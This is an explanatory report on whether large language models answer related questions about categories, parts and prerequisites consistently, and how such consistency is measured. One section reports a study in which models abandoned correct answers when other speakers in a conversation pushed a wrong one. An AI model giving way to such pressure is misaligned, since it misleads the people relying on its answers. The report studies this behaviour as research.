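# Conceptual consistency in large language models: testing whether a model's concepts hold together

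## Concepts, the relations between them, and what consistency requires

A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, may answer "yes" to "Is a robin a bird?", "yes" to "Is a bird an animal?" and "no" to "Is a robin an animal?" These answers cannot all be true. Researchers who study conceptual consistency look for such contradictions to learn about the concepts behind a model's words. A concept is what someone grasps when they sort, name or reason about things as a kind, but in most of the tests it is only an entry in a dictionary or database.

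*Reasoning about concepts with LLMs* (Uceda-Sosa, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an insurer's chatbot to show why consistency matters in practice. If a policy covers vehicles, the chatbot has to treat vans, scooters and cruiser motorcycles as vehicles every time a customer asks, or the rule about vehicles is of little use.

### How researchers read a model's answer

Given some text, a language model computes the probability that each token, a word or piece of a word, comes next. After the question "Is a robin an animal?", a researcher can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and take the more probable one as the answer. If "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.45, the answer counts as "no", even though a quarter of the probability went to other tokens.

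Small changes in wording can change which answer a model gives the highest probability. In *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*, Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022) first took the most likely next word as the model's answer, but the results were noisy. They then put each question in several phrasings, allowed seven pairs of answer words, from "Yes/No" to "On/Off", and took whichever combination the model gave the highest probability. The smaller models in the OPT family, a set of open models from 2022, also tended to answer "yes" whatever the question. To correct for this, the researchers paired every true fact with a false one, so that a model could not score well by always answering "yes".

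The alternative is to let the model write freely and sort its text into "yes" or "no" afterwards, but the model can then give replies that are neither. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues got such a reply when they asked Mixtral-8x7B, a model from 2023, whether an orthopedic pediatric surgeon is an infection control physician. The model wrote that such a surgeon might work in infection control, but not as a primary field. The researchers judged this technically correct but still marked it inconsistent, because the model had answered a plain "no" to dozens of similar questions. Some reported inconsistencies therefore result as much from a scoring rule as from a contradiction.

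As a language model turns input text into output probabilities, it computes a list of numbers for each token at each layer, called the token's hidden state. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to extract information from these numbers.

### Six relations and their logic

Whether a set of answers is contradictory depends on which relations the questions are about, and six relations recur in the tests. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) defines several of them by the sentences that native speakers accept. "Robin" is a hyponym of "bird" if speakers accept "A robin is a kind of bird", and "wheel" is a meronym of "car" if they accept "A car has wheels" or "A wheel is part of a car".

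The two logical properties that matter most are symmetry and transitivity. A relation is symmetric if, whenever it links A to B, it also links B to A. It is transitive if, whenever it links A to B and B to C, it also links A to C. A one-way relation has a reverse relation, which describes the same pair in the opposite order.

| Relation | Example | Symmetric? | Transitive? | Reverse relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
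| Hypernymy (more general term) | "bird" is a hypernym of "robin" | No | Yes | Hyponymy |
| Hyponymy (more specific term) | "robin" is a hyponym of "bird" | No | Yes | Hypernymy |
| Synonymy (same meaning) | "pipe" and "tube" | Yes | Only within one sense | Itself |
| Antonymy (opposite meaning) | "wet" and "dry" | Yes | No | Itself |
| Meronymy (part) | "wheel" is a meronym of "car" | No | Disputed | Holonymy |
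| Holonymy (whole) | "car" is a holonym of "wheel" | No | Disputed | Meronymy |

The kind-of relations are the most regular of the six, which helps explain why so much of the research is about them. The others require more careful treatment.

On a strict definition, usually credited to Leibniz, two expressions are synonyms if swapping one for the other never changes whether a sentence is true. Synonymy in this sense is transitive, because if A can always replace B, and B can always replace C, then A can always replace C. Hardly any pair of words meets this definition, so Miller and colleagues settle for synonymy relative to a context. "Plank" can replace "board" when the topic is carpentry, and "committee" can replace it when the topic is companies, but "plank" and "committee" are not synonyms in either context. They also think synonymy is best seen as one end of a scale of similarity, along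 which a series of small differences can add up to a large one.

Antonymy cannot be transitive. "Wet" is the opposite of "dry" and "dry" is the opposite of "wet", so transitivity would make "wet" its own opposite. Someone who is rich is not poor, but a person can be neither, so a model that answers "no" to both "Is she rich?" and "Is she poor?" has not contradicted itself. Antonymy also holds between particular words more than between meanings. "Rise" and "fall" are antonyms, as are "ascend" and "descend", but Miller and colleagues report that most people hesitate when asked whether "rise" and "descend" are.

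### The dispute over part-of

Linguists and philosophers disagree most about whether the part-whole relation is transitive. A finger is part of a hand and a hand is part of a body, so a finger is part of a body. But although a handle is part of a door and a door is part of a house, "The handle is part of the house" sounds odd. Miller and colleagues call the relation transitive "with qualifications". Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, treat it as non-transitive and test transitivity only for hypernymy and hyponymy.

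Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann (1987), in *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, trace the trouble to the word "part", which in their account covers six relations:

- component and object (pedal, bike)
- member and collection (ship, fleet)
- portion and mass (slice, pie)
- stuff and object (steel, car)
- feature and activity (paying, shopping)
- place and area (the Everglades, Florida)

Transitivity holds as long as an argument uses only one of these and can fail when it mixes them. Simpson's arm is part of Simpson, and Simpson is part of the Philosophy Department, but the arm is not part of the department, because the arm is a component of Simpson while Simpson is a member of the department. They explain the door handle in a similar way: the listener takes "part of" to mean "attached to", which is not transitive. Saying "door handle" instead of "handle" removes most of the oddness.

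In *A Note on the Transitivity of Parthood*, the philosopher Achille Varzi (2006) defends transitivity without dividing parthood into separate relations. He argues that the door handle is part of the house. It adds to the house's mass and shape, fills some of the space the house fills, and is destroyed if the house is. But it has no function in the house as a whole. "Functional part" combines two conditions, that x is part of y and that x does something for y. The handle is part of both the door and the house, but having a function in the door does not guarantee that it has one in the house. On this view, the counterexamples show only that the narrower relation of functional parthood is not transitive.

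A researcher who scores a language model's answer "The handle is not part of the house" as an error has sided with Varzi in this dispute. The model may be using "part" in the narrower sense that many English speakers prefer. Chains of components, such as carburetor, engine and car, make safer test items. But if a model answers "yes" when asked whether the carburetor is part of the car, that does not prove it inferred this from the other two relations, since text about cars may well state it outright.

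### Three knowledge graphs

Researchers who need many questions usually write them from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as concepts and the named relations between them. "A dog has a tail" becomes the triple (dog, HasA, tail). Much of the material for these questions comes from three graphs.

WordNet is a dictionary of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. It groups words into synsets, sets of synonyms that each stand for one meaning, so {board, plank} and {board, committee} are separate entries. It held more than 118,000 word forms and 90,000 senses by Miller's count (*WordNet*, 1995). It splits the part-of relation into component, member and stuff, so researchers can avoid some of the problems that Winston and colleagues describe in chains that mix different kinds of part. Open English Wordnet (2025), a successor, moves proper nouns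 into a separate resource in its edition of 31 December 2025.

ConceptNet is broader and looser. It grew out of a project that collected common-sense statements from the public, and it adds material from Wiktionary, WordNet, word games and other sources. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) reports over 21 million links among more than 8 million nodes, with 36 core relations that include UsedFor and CapableOf as well as IsA and PartOf. A node generally represents a word or phrase, not a meaning, so chaining facts together can produce false conclusions. For example, a tree is a plant, and a plant, in another sense, is a kind of factory. If both facts pass through a single node for "plant", transitivity implies that a tree is a kind of factory. A test that doesn't separate the two senses would mark a model wrong for correctly rejecting that conclusion.

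Wikidata is a general database maintained by thousands of contributors. Each item has a number ("medical specialist" is Q3332438). About a third of the items have been records of scholarly articles, which The Signpost (2026) reports are now kept separate from the main graph. Wikidata has two relations that resemble kind-of. "Subclass of" links a category to a wider one, and "instance of" links a thing to its category. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues merged the two because they considered Wikidata's distinction between them arbitrary. Merging them is workable in a small graph that someone can inspect, but "instance of" is not transitive in general. For example, Fido is an instance of dog, and dog is an instance of species, but Fido is not a species.

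### From four facts to fifteen questions

The deductive closure of a graph consists of its stated facts and all the facts that follow from them by fixed rules. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues use four rules for kind-of hierarchies: every member of a category is also a member of the wider category; the wider category has some members that the narrower one lacks; kind-of is transitive; and whatever is true of every member of a category is true of every member of its subcategories, which is called property inheritance.

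Take three kind-of facts and one property:

1. A robin is a bird.
2. A bird is a vertebrate.
3. A vertebrate is an animal.
4. Every vertebrate has a backbone.

Transitivity applied to facts 1 and 2 makes a robin a vertebrate. Applied to 2 and 3, it makes a bird an animal. Joining "a robin is a vertebrate" to fact 3 makes a robin an animal. Inheritance then carries the backbone down from vertebrates to birds and to robins. The closure holds nine facts, and each licenses a question whose answer should be "yes":

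- Is a robin a bird? Is a bird a vertebrate? Is a vertebrate an animal?
- Is a robin a vertebrate? Is a bird an animal? Is a robin an animal?
- Does every vertebrate have a backbone? Does every bird? Does every robin?

The rule that a wider category has extra members adds six questions whose answer should be "no":

- Is every bird a robin? Is every vertebrate a bird? Is every animal a vertebrate?
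- Is every vertebrate a robin? Is every animal a bird? Is every animal a robin?

The rules and the four facts don't determine the answer to "Does every animal have a backbone?", because properties pass down a hierarchy but not up. The true answer is "no", since worms have no backbone.

The number of kind-of facts grows quickly with the length of the chain. A chain of *n* concepts has *n* − 1 stated links and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 kind-of facts in its closure. WordNet's path from canary to animal runs through finch, passerine, bird and vertebrate, so it has five stated links and its closure contains fifteen facts.

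Inheritance works only if the property holds for every member of the category. "Birds fly" is a fair generalization, but it does not apply to penguins. Miller and colleagues had the same problem while building WordNet, and they created a separate entry for wheeled vehicles so that sleds would not inherit wheels from "vehicle." The property must also belong to the members rather than to the category itself. Being a biological kingdom is a property of the category "animal," so a robin does not inherit it.

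### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy depends on whether each answer is true, while consistency depends on whether the answers are compatible with one another. In the table below, four imaginary models answer six questions. The correct answer is "yes" to three of them (Is a robin a bird? Is a bird an animal? Is a robin an animal?) and "no" to the other three (Is a robin a fish? Is a fish a plant? Is a robin a plant?).

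| Model | Robin–bird, bird–animal, robin–animal | Robin–fish, fish–plant, robin–plant | Correct | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes, yes, yes | no, no, no | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| B | yes, yes, no | no, no, no | 5 of 6 | No |
| C | no, no, no | yes, yes, yes | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| D | no, no, no | yes, yes, no | 1 of 6 | No |

Model C gets every answer wrong but is consistent, because its answers that robins are fish and that fish are plants imply its third answer, that robins are plants. Model B gets far more answers right, but its answer to the last step contradicts its earlier ones. Accuracy and consistency are not wholly independent, since true statements cannot contradict one another, and a model that gets every answer right must therefore be consistent. Below a perfect score, though, accuracy is a poor guide to consistency.

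A model can also appear consistent by giving every question the same answer. If it answers "yes" to all six questions, it gets half of them right and never violates transitivity. Reversed questions reveal the problem, because the model will agree both that every robin is a bird and that every bird is a robin. A model that always answers "no" is harder to detect, because it never accepts a statement that would commit it to another. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues therefore use a separate label, "incomplete", when a model answers "no" to every question in a set where all the answers should be "yes", reasoning that it may just lack the knowledge.

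### Two meanings of "conceptual consistency"

The consistency in these examples is logical. A set of answers is logically consistent if they can all be true together, given the rules of the relations they concern. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues use "conceptual consistency" in this sense. Sahu and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2022 as the name of a metric, use it to mean how well a model's knowledge of related facts predicts whether it answers a question correctly. "Predictive consistency" is a clearer name for this second sense.

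One of their examples shows how predictive consistency can differ from logical consistency. The main question is whether the peak of a mountain almost always reaches above the tree line. The related facts include that trees grow on mountains, that mountains can have tundra, and that trees do not grow on tundra. These facts share concepts with the main question but do not entail its answer, so a model can get all of them right and the main question wrong without contradicting itself. That result still counts against predictive consistency, because the model's success on the related facts would lead us to expect a correct answer to the main question. If a model fails on both the related facts and the main question, the result counts in favour of predictive consistency, even if the model's answers contradict one another.

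The two kinds of consistency also require different evidence. Three answers about a robin are enough to establish a logical contradiction, but predictive consistency is a correlation, so it can be measured only across many questions. A low score on the 2022 metric is therefore no evidence that a model contradicts itself, and a list of contradictions does not by itself show that it is hard to predict which questions the model will answer correctly.

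## Predicting a model's answers from what it knows of related concepts

Predictive consistency was originally meant to let a person who has seen what a model knows about mountains tell whether its next answer about mountains will be right. People often make such predictions about one another. For example, someone who cannot say what a mortgage is will probably be wrong about refinancing. Sahu and colleagues hoped for models to which people could apply a "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for the ability to infer what someone else knows or believes. Their idea also resembles conceptual-role theories in philosophy, according to which having a concept consists partly in connecting it with others.

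A model can serve this aim without being very accurate, as long as its mistakes fall where people would expect them from the gaps in its related knowledge.

### From a question to a score

The main questions come from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions whose writers took their concepts from ConceptNet. Sahu and colleagues put each one in yes-or-no form and call it the anchor query. They then work through five steps:

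1. They find the question's concepts in ConceptNet.
2. They collect the facts that link those concepts directly, with no other concept in between.
3. They turn each fact into a question with a template for its relation. The fact that mountains have the property of being tall becomes "Are mountains tall?"
4. They add a false partner for each true fact, so that half of the background questions have the answer "no".
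5. They put the background questions and the main question to the model in five prompt forms and keep its likeliest answer.

Each main question then has two scores. The background score is the share of its background questions that the model answers correctly. The anchor score is 1 if the model answers the main question correctly and 0 otherwise.

The metric measures how well the background scores predict the anchor scores. To compute it, rank the main questions from the highest background score to the lowest. At each rank *k*, precision *P*(*k*) is the share of the first *k* main questions that the model got right. Average precision is the mean of *P*(*k*) over the ranks where the model was right:

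AP = (1/*R*) × Σ *P*(*k*) × *y*(*k*)

Here *y*(*k*) is the anchor score of the question at rank *k*, and *R* is the total number of main questions the model got right. The table shows the calculation for an invented example with five questions.

| Rank | Background score | Main question | Precision at this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.8 | wrong | not counted |
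| 3 | 0.6 | right | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.5 | right | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.3 | wrong | not counted |

The mean of 1.00, 0.67 and 0.75 is 0.81. If the model had got the first three questions right and the last two wrong, the score would have been 1.00.

A background fact can be relevant to a question in two ways. It is constructively relevant if it is a step towards the answer, as "a robin is a bird" is a step towards "a robin is an animal". It is conceptually relevant if it is about the same concepts, whether or not the answer follows from it. Sahu and colleagues choose background facts by conceptual relevance, so facts about trees and tundra can serve as background to a question about the tree line.

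Choosing facts by conceptual relevance lets a program collect them automatically, but it makes a single failure hard to interpret. A model that correctly says that trees grow on mountains but gets a question about the tree line wrong may understand both concepts and lack another fact about altitude.

### What the 2022 models did

Sahu and colleagues drew background facts from 14 ConceptNet relations and tested three families of models. The OPT models had up to 66 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The GPT-style models from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had up to 6 billion. The T0 models, which their developers had trained further on many tasks phrased as prompts, had up to 11 billion. All of these models date from 2021 or 2022 and are far weaker than current ones.

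Consistency generally rose with model size, although it did not improve between the OPT models with 30 and 66 billion parameters. It also varied with the prompt, the concept and the relation. For instance, background facts about what someone desires gave different results from facts about what causes what. The paper plots the consistency scores without printing their values, so these differences are hard to quantify.

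The false partners guard against the smaller OPT models' tendency to answer "yes" and also correct for a milder bias. Suppose a model answers "yes" to nine of ten true facts and to seven of their ten false partners. It scores 0.9 on the true facts alone but 0.6 on all twenty questions, because it rejected only three of the false partners.

Even with false partners, background scores cannot predict which main questions a model that always says "yes" will get right. Such a model has a background score of 0.5 on every main question, and it gets a main question right whenever the correct answer is "yes". Its average precision can still be high.

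### How accuracy enters the score

When every question has the same background score, all the questions tie in the ranking, and average precision equals the share that the model got right. In the five-question example, that share is 0.60. Putting the five questions in random order gives a higher figure, 0.73 on average, because the sample is so small. With 1,000 questions and 600 right answers, a random order averages 0.603.

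So an uninformative ranking scores about as much as the model's accuracy, and a more accurate model looks more consistent even if its knowledge of related concepts doesn't predict its answers. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for judging image-analysis software, gives the average precision of a random classifier as the share of positive cases in the data. In Sahu and colleagues' metric, the positive cases are the right answers, so their share is the model's accuracy. Sahu and colleagues report no score for an uninformative ranking. This criticism of their metric is based on this report's own calculation, not a published paper.

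The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) avoids this problem because an uninformative ranking gets 0.5 at any level of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a question the model got right has a higher background score than a question it got wrong, with ties counting as half. The example has three right answers and two wrong ones, which make six pairs. The right answer has the higher background score in four of them, so the AUROC is 0.67.

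The next table compares the example with two other invented models.

| Invented model | Accuracy | Average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five-question example | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| The same, plus a sixth question with background score 0.2, answered wrongly | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Nine of ten questions right, all with the same background score | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The third model has the highest average precision, yet its background scores don't identify the question it will get wrong. The sixth question in the second row shows another weakness of average precision. The model knew little about the concepts and answered incorrectly, as its background score predicted. This raises AUROC but leaves average precision unchanged, because questions ranked below the last right answer don't affect it.

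*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) points out that whether a metric should depend on the share of positive cases varies with context. Average precision is still useful to someone who plans to trust only a model's most promising answers and needs to know how many of those will be right, which depends partly on the model's accuracy. But it is a poor choice for comparing how well two models' concepts hold together.

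This affects most of the findings from 2022. Larger models also did better on other metrics, so their higher consistency may partly or wholly reflect higher accuracy. Likewise, a model may seem more consistent on one relation than another because it answers questions about that relation more accurately. Computing AUROC from the same answers would show how much of each difference remains.

### Prerequisites in mathematics

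Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, ask nearly the same question with much newer models. They start from Knowledge Space Theory, a 1980s theory of learning in which mastering a concept requires first mastering its prerequisites. For example, someone who can solve quadratic equations should be able to solve linear ones.

The researchers took 4,118 school mathematics questions that 18,066 students had worked on and used GPT-4.1-mini to label each question with concepts from New York State's list of 480. They counted one question as a prerequisite of another only if every concept in the first was needed for some concept in the second. For each question that a model answered correctly, they computed the share of its prerequisite questions that the model also answered correctly.

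Cui and colleagues note that this share tends to rise with accuracy, a problem the 2022 metric also has. Subtracting accuracy from the share roughly corrects for this. If a model's right answers were scattered at random, it would get prerequisite questions right about as often as any others, and the difference would be close to zero. The "difference" column in the table gives the result of this subtraction, which the paper does not make.

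| | Accuracy | Prerequisites right, given a right answer | Difference | Right answers with every prerequisite right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.559 | 0.638 | 0.079 | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.716 | 0.790 | 0.074 | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.840 | 0.849 | 0.009 | 31.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.012 | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.925 | 0.939 | 0.014 | 48.2% |
| Students | 0.796 | 0.936 | 0.140 | 72.7% |

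For the three most accurate models in the table, a right answer is almost no help in predicting whether the model also gets the prerequisites right. Qwen3-80B got only 7.5% of all questions wrong, so it had little room to do better, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini got about twice that share wrong. Among students, the link is strong. Part of the difference in any row may arise because prerequisite questions are easier, which would raise the figure even for a learner whose knowledge had no structure.

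The labels also contain errors. The researchers checked 400 questions by hand and found 317 labelled correctly. The gap between models and people remained on those 317. Of the questions the best model answered correctly, it also got every prerequisite right for 55.7%, compared with 81.6% for the students.

In a second experiment, the researchers showed the models three solved examples before each question. If the models built harder skills on easier ones, examples of the prerequisites ought to help most. Prerequisite examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-80B by half a percentage point and slightly lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B, while examples of the same skill or with similar wording helped more. The researchers conclude that the models mainly match patterns in the examples. This experiment is weaker evidence than the table, because a model that already knows the prerequisites would also gain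 little from seeing them again.

### Related knowledge and resistance to pressure

Another way to deal with accuracy is to hold it fixed. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied only facts that a model got right every time they asked. They tested whether the model's knowledge of related facts predicts how well it keeps to the right answer when given misleading context. One model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. When other speakers in the conversation agreed on Jacob Palis, it switched to Palis.

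They built a set of 2,000 facts with about eight related facts each, covering prerequisites, implications and associated topics. They asked each main question 30 times and each related question ten times. A fact's score, which they call Neighbor-Consistency Belief, is the share of right answers to the main question multiplied by the geometric mean of the shares for the related questions. They kept only facts whose main question was answered correctly all 30 times, so the scores differed only because of the answers to related questions.

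The next table compares the top and bottom 35% of facts by this score. It shows the percentage by which the model's accuracy fell after other speakers gave or hinted at a wrong answer.

| Model | Related facts well known | Related facts poorly known |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7 | 28.3 |

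In all four models, answers backed by little related knowledge were more fragile, by roughly ten points. Xu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found no clear trend in the gap with size. This is better evidence for the value of related knowledge than the 2022 scores, but it concerns whether a model will stick to a right answer rather than which questions it will get right. Familiarity may account for some of the gap, because a model tends to learn both the main fact and the facts around it from texts about a famous subject.

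### Knowledge that clusters in a graph

A third approach predicts how much a model knows about a whole entity, such as a person, country or drug, instead of its answers to individual questions. In *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models*, Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025) turned facts from five knowledge graphs into statements and asked five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to label each one true or false. (This Sahu is not the one behind the 2022 metric.) An entity's score is the share of its facts that the model labels true. Entities connected by a fact had similar scores, closer than those of entities picked at random. In one sample, the countries formed a neighbourhood with high scores, while players and events from football history formed one with low scores.

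Two features of the design probably exaggerate the effect. First, all the statements were true, so a model that tends to answer "true" scores well even on facts it doesn't know. Comparison with random entities corrects for this bias if it is equally strong on every topic, but not if it varies between topics. Second, a fact that connects two entities counts towards both their scores, so an entity with only two or three facts in the graph will have a score similar to its neighbours' partly because they share data.

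The practical gain from using neighbouring entities was modest. In *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* (2025), an earlier paper, Sahu, Qi and colleagues trained networks to predict an entity's score. With only a text description of each entity, the networks had an average error of between 0.14 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding information from neighbours reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03.

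*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) gives reason to doubt that a model that does well on one part of a subject will reliably do well on the rest. It reports that models' performance varied greatly between prediction tasks drawn from the same dataset, and that good performance on the fields researchers could check often did not carry over to a particular field they could not check.

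### Prediction without concepts

Researchers can also predict a model's success without asking it about related concepts. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models' hidden states after the models had processed a question but before they answered. Probes trained on trivia predicted whether the models would answer other sets of factual questions correctly, but did poorly on mathematics. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes training one model to predict whether another's answers are right. Given only the question, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B predicted Qwen's successes about equally well, and they also predicted Llama's about equally well, so neither seemed to have special information about itself.

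Similar spelling can help predict a model's answers. One part of the predictor in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) adjusts its forecast for a question using results on the 30 most similar questions, with similarity measured by shared sequences of three to five characters. Questions about the same concepts often share words, so a background score might predict success because of this overlap in wording. To show that concepts matter, a test would need to show that conceptually related facts predict success better than similarly worded questions do.

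### Whether people can make the prediction

The original aim was for people to predict a model's answers, but average precision measures only how well a ranking by background score predicts them. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) tested people's predictions. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task.

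For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the pattern was regular enough for Vafa and colleagues to train a small language model to predict it, with an AUROC of 0.81. They then used these predicted beliefs to score eight models on how well their answers matched what people would expect. GPT-4 came first when right and wrong answers counted equally, but last, by a small margin, when the scoring represented users who would rely on a model only if they were 99% sure of it. People who had seen it succeed expected too much of it. Llama-2-70B gave a simpler example of the problem. It worked out an economic quantity correctly, which raised people's confidence that it could do a basic sum, but it then got the sum wrong.

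Instruction can help people judge when to rely on a model. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people which of 20 questions they would rely on GPT-3.5 to answer, then taught them descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and asked again. Eighteen people improved. But participants saw the same questions both times and there was no control group, so practice may explain some of the gain.

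The improvement was also uneven across topics. Participants' accuracy at predicting the model's failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues think people matched some questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply.

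## Asking sets of yes/no questions about a hierarchy of categories

An early way to look for contradictions about categories was to have a model fill in a blank. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) gave BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts missing words, pairs of sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". In the positive sentences, BERT always gave the true category a higher probability than an unrelated one, such as "insect" for a hammer. In the negative sentences, it should have given the unrelated category the higher probability, since a hammer is not an insect, but it never did. For a robin, the larger version of BERT gave "bird" and "robin" as the two most likely words, with or without the "not".

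Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found much the same in a far larger set of facts. BERT completed both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog". But when they trained BERT to label simple artificial sentences as true or false, it classified new ones perfectly, so it could learn negation. Ettinger also found that the larger BERT preferred the true completion in a handful of more natural negative sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". People have little reason to write any sentence that begins "A robin is not a", and a blank, unlike a yes/no question, gives the model no way to reject a statement.

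### Five types of question cluster

The 2024 test by Uceda-Sosa and colleagues at IBM has 119 clusters of yes/no questions, divided into five types. All the questions in a cluster should receive the same answer. The researchers took a small hierarchy of medical specialists from Wikidata, derived every statement that follows logically from it, and wrote most questions in four wordings. To test the link between "surgeon" and "medical specialist", for example, they asked whether a surgeon is a medical specialist, whether a surgeon is a type of medical specialist, whether a surgeon is also a medical specialist, and whether every surgeon is a medical specialist.

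| Cluster type | What it covers | Sample question | Right answer | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | A link in the graph | Is a surgeon a type of medical specialist? | Yes | 15 |
| Inverse | The same link reversed | Is every medical specialist a surgeon? | No | 15 |
| Negative | Two categories with no link | Is a surgeon a hypnotherapist? | No | 66 |
| Path | A chain of links | Is an orthopedic pediatric surgeon a medical specialist? | Yes | 12 |
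| Inheritance | A property passed down | Is the field of occupation of an orthopedic pediatric surgeon surgery? | Yes | 11 |

A cluster counts as inconsistent if the model's answers are mixed, and as incomplete if every answer is wrong.

### Results for medical specialists

The researchers tested nine open models from 2022 and 2023. They then stated the facts that models had missed, such as "every orthopedic surgeon is a surgeon", in the prompt and asked again.

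| Model | Clusters failed, simple prompt | Clusters failed, facts added | Inheritance clusters failed (of 11), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 41.2% | 14.3% | 4, then 3 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 34.5% | 9.2% | 4, then 0 |
| Flan-UL2 | 32.8% | 13.4% | 6, then 3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, compressed version | 31.9% | 10.1% | 4, then 3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 26.9% | 10.9% | 5, then 1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25.2% | 10.1% | 4, then 3 |
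| Falcon-180B | 19.3% | 11.8% | 4, then 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 16.0% | 6.7% | 4, then 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.2% | 5.0% | 4, then 0 |

The paper labels its overall percentages "inconsistent", but they match the counts for the separate cluster types only if they include the few incomplete clusters. Without those, the range is 9% to 38% instead of 9% to 41%. A model that answered "no" to everything would get 38 clusters (32%) entirely wrong, and four of the nine models did no better than that. Larger models were not reliably more consistent: the smallest Mistral model did best, and Llama-2-13B did better than Llama-2-70B.

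Every model failed at least four of the eleven inheritance clusters, and seven failed exactly four. If those seven failed the same four, the questions may be part of the problem. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues acknowledge that the best answer to the sample question in the first table is "orthopedic pediatric surgery" rather than "surgery". A model that says "no" for that reason has a defensible answer but still fails the cluster. Questions about invented categories avoid this problem, since a model cannot already know a more specific answer.

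Adding the missing facts reduced failures by between 4 and 27 percentage points. This is useful for a company that wants a chatbot to follow the company's definitions, but the second round tested something different from the first because the prompt now contained many of the answers. The remaining failures were often failures to use information in the prompt.

The benefit did not extend reliably to personal finance, where the researchers used a single chain of concepts leading to "home equity loan". In the paper's overall comparison, four models improved by 9 to 15 clusters out of 84, while five got worse by 2 to 5. Most of the models that got worse had made few errors to begin with. The researchers doubt that the small declines are statistically significant.

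They also wrote ten short policies to show how such errors would affect an application. One allowed only pediatric surgeons to operate on patients under 18. For each policy, they asked two questions about each of seven kinds of specialist, such as whether every orthopedic surgeon may treat such patients. The models got 14% to 66% of the answers wrong, and gave at least one wrong answer on four to all ten of the policies.

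### Eight domains in 2025

A medical hierarchy with 119 clusters is too small to show how common these failures are. In *Conceptual Diagnostics for Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, Uceda-Sosa, Chang and colleagues (2025) extended the method to eight Wikidata domains: academic disciplines, dishes, finance products, home appliances, medical occupations, music genres, natural disasters and software. For each domain, they chose a top category, one property and 10 to 20 specific categories, and a program extracted the hierarchy between them. The resulting set has over 30,000 questions covering more than 6,000 deducible links.

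They tested eleven open models from four families, the newest from early 2025. About 10% of clusters were inconsistent. The rate was no lower in larger models or later versions, and even DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, gave inconsistent answers to some clusters. By contrast, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* that large reasoning models were more consistent than small models, though still imperfect, on questions about time, space and kinship.

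In about another 2% of clusters, the model gave the same answer to every question but disagreed with Wikidata, which the researchers call consistent disagreement. In about 85% of these cases the model denied a link that Wikidata contains, and in the rest it asserted one that Wikidata lacks. When a model consistently denies a link, it may be missing a fact, or Wikidata may be wrong.

All the models were unusually inconsistent about music genres. The 100 most disputed links accounted for 48.8% of all disagreements. Many concerned English folk and country music, jamgrass (a mix of bluegrass and improvised rock) and Christmas music. Some Wikidata contributors use "country music" for folk music in general, and others for a particular North American genre. Mixed answers about whether one of these genres is a kind of the other may reflect the same disagreement among the people who wrote the model's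 training text.

### Other tests of kind-of relations

In *LLM-Hype*, Ji, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked models, including commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, whether statements of the form "A is a subclass of B" were true. They used 100 true and 100 false pairs. Some prompts gave only the statement, while others added definitions, information from the hierarchy, or both. Three models they examined closely had little trouble with familiar pairs such as person and astronaut but did worse on technical terms from environmental science. Definitions generally helped more than information from the hierarchy.

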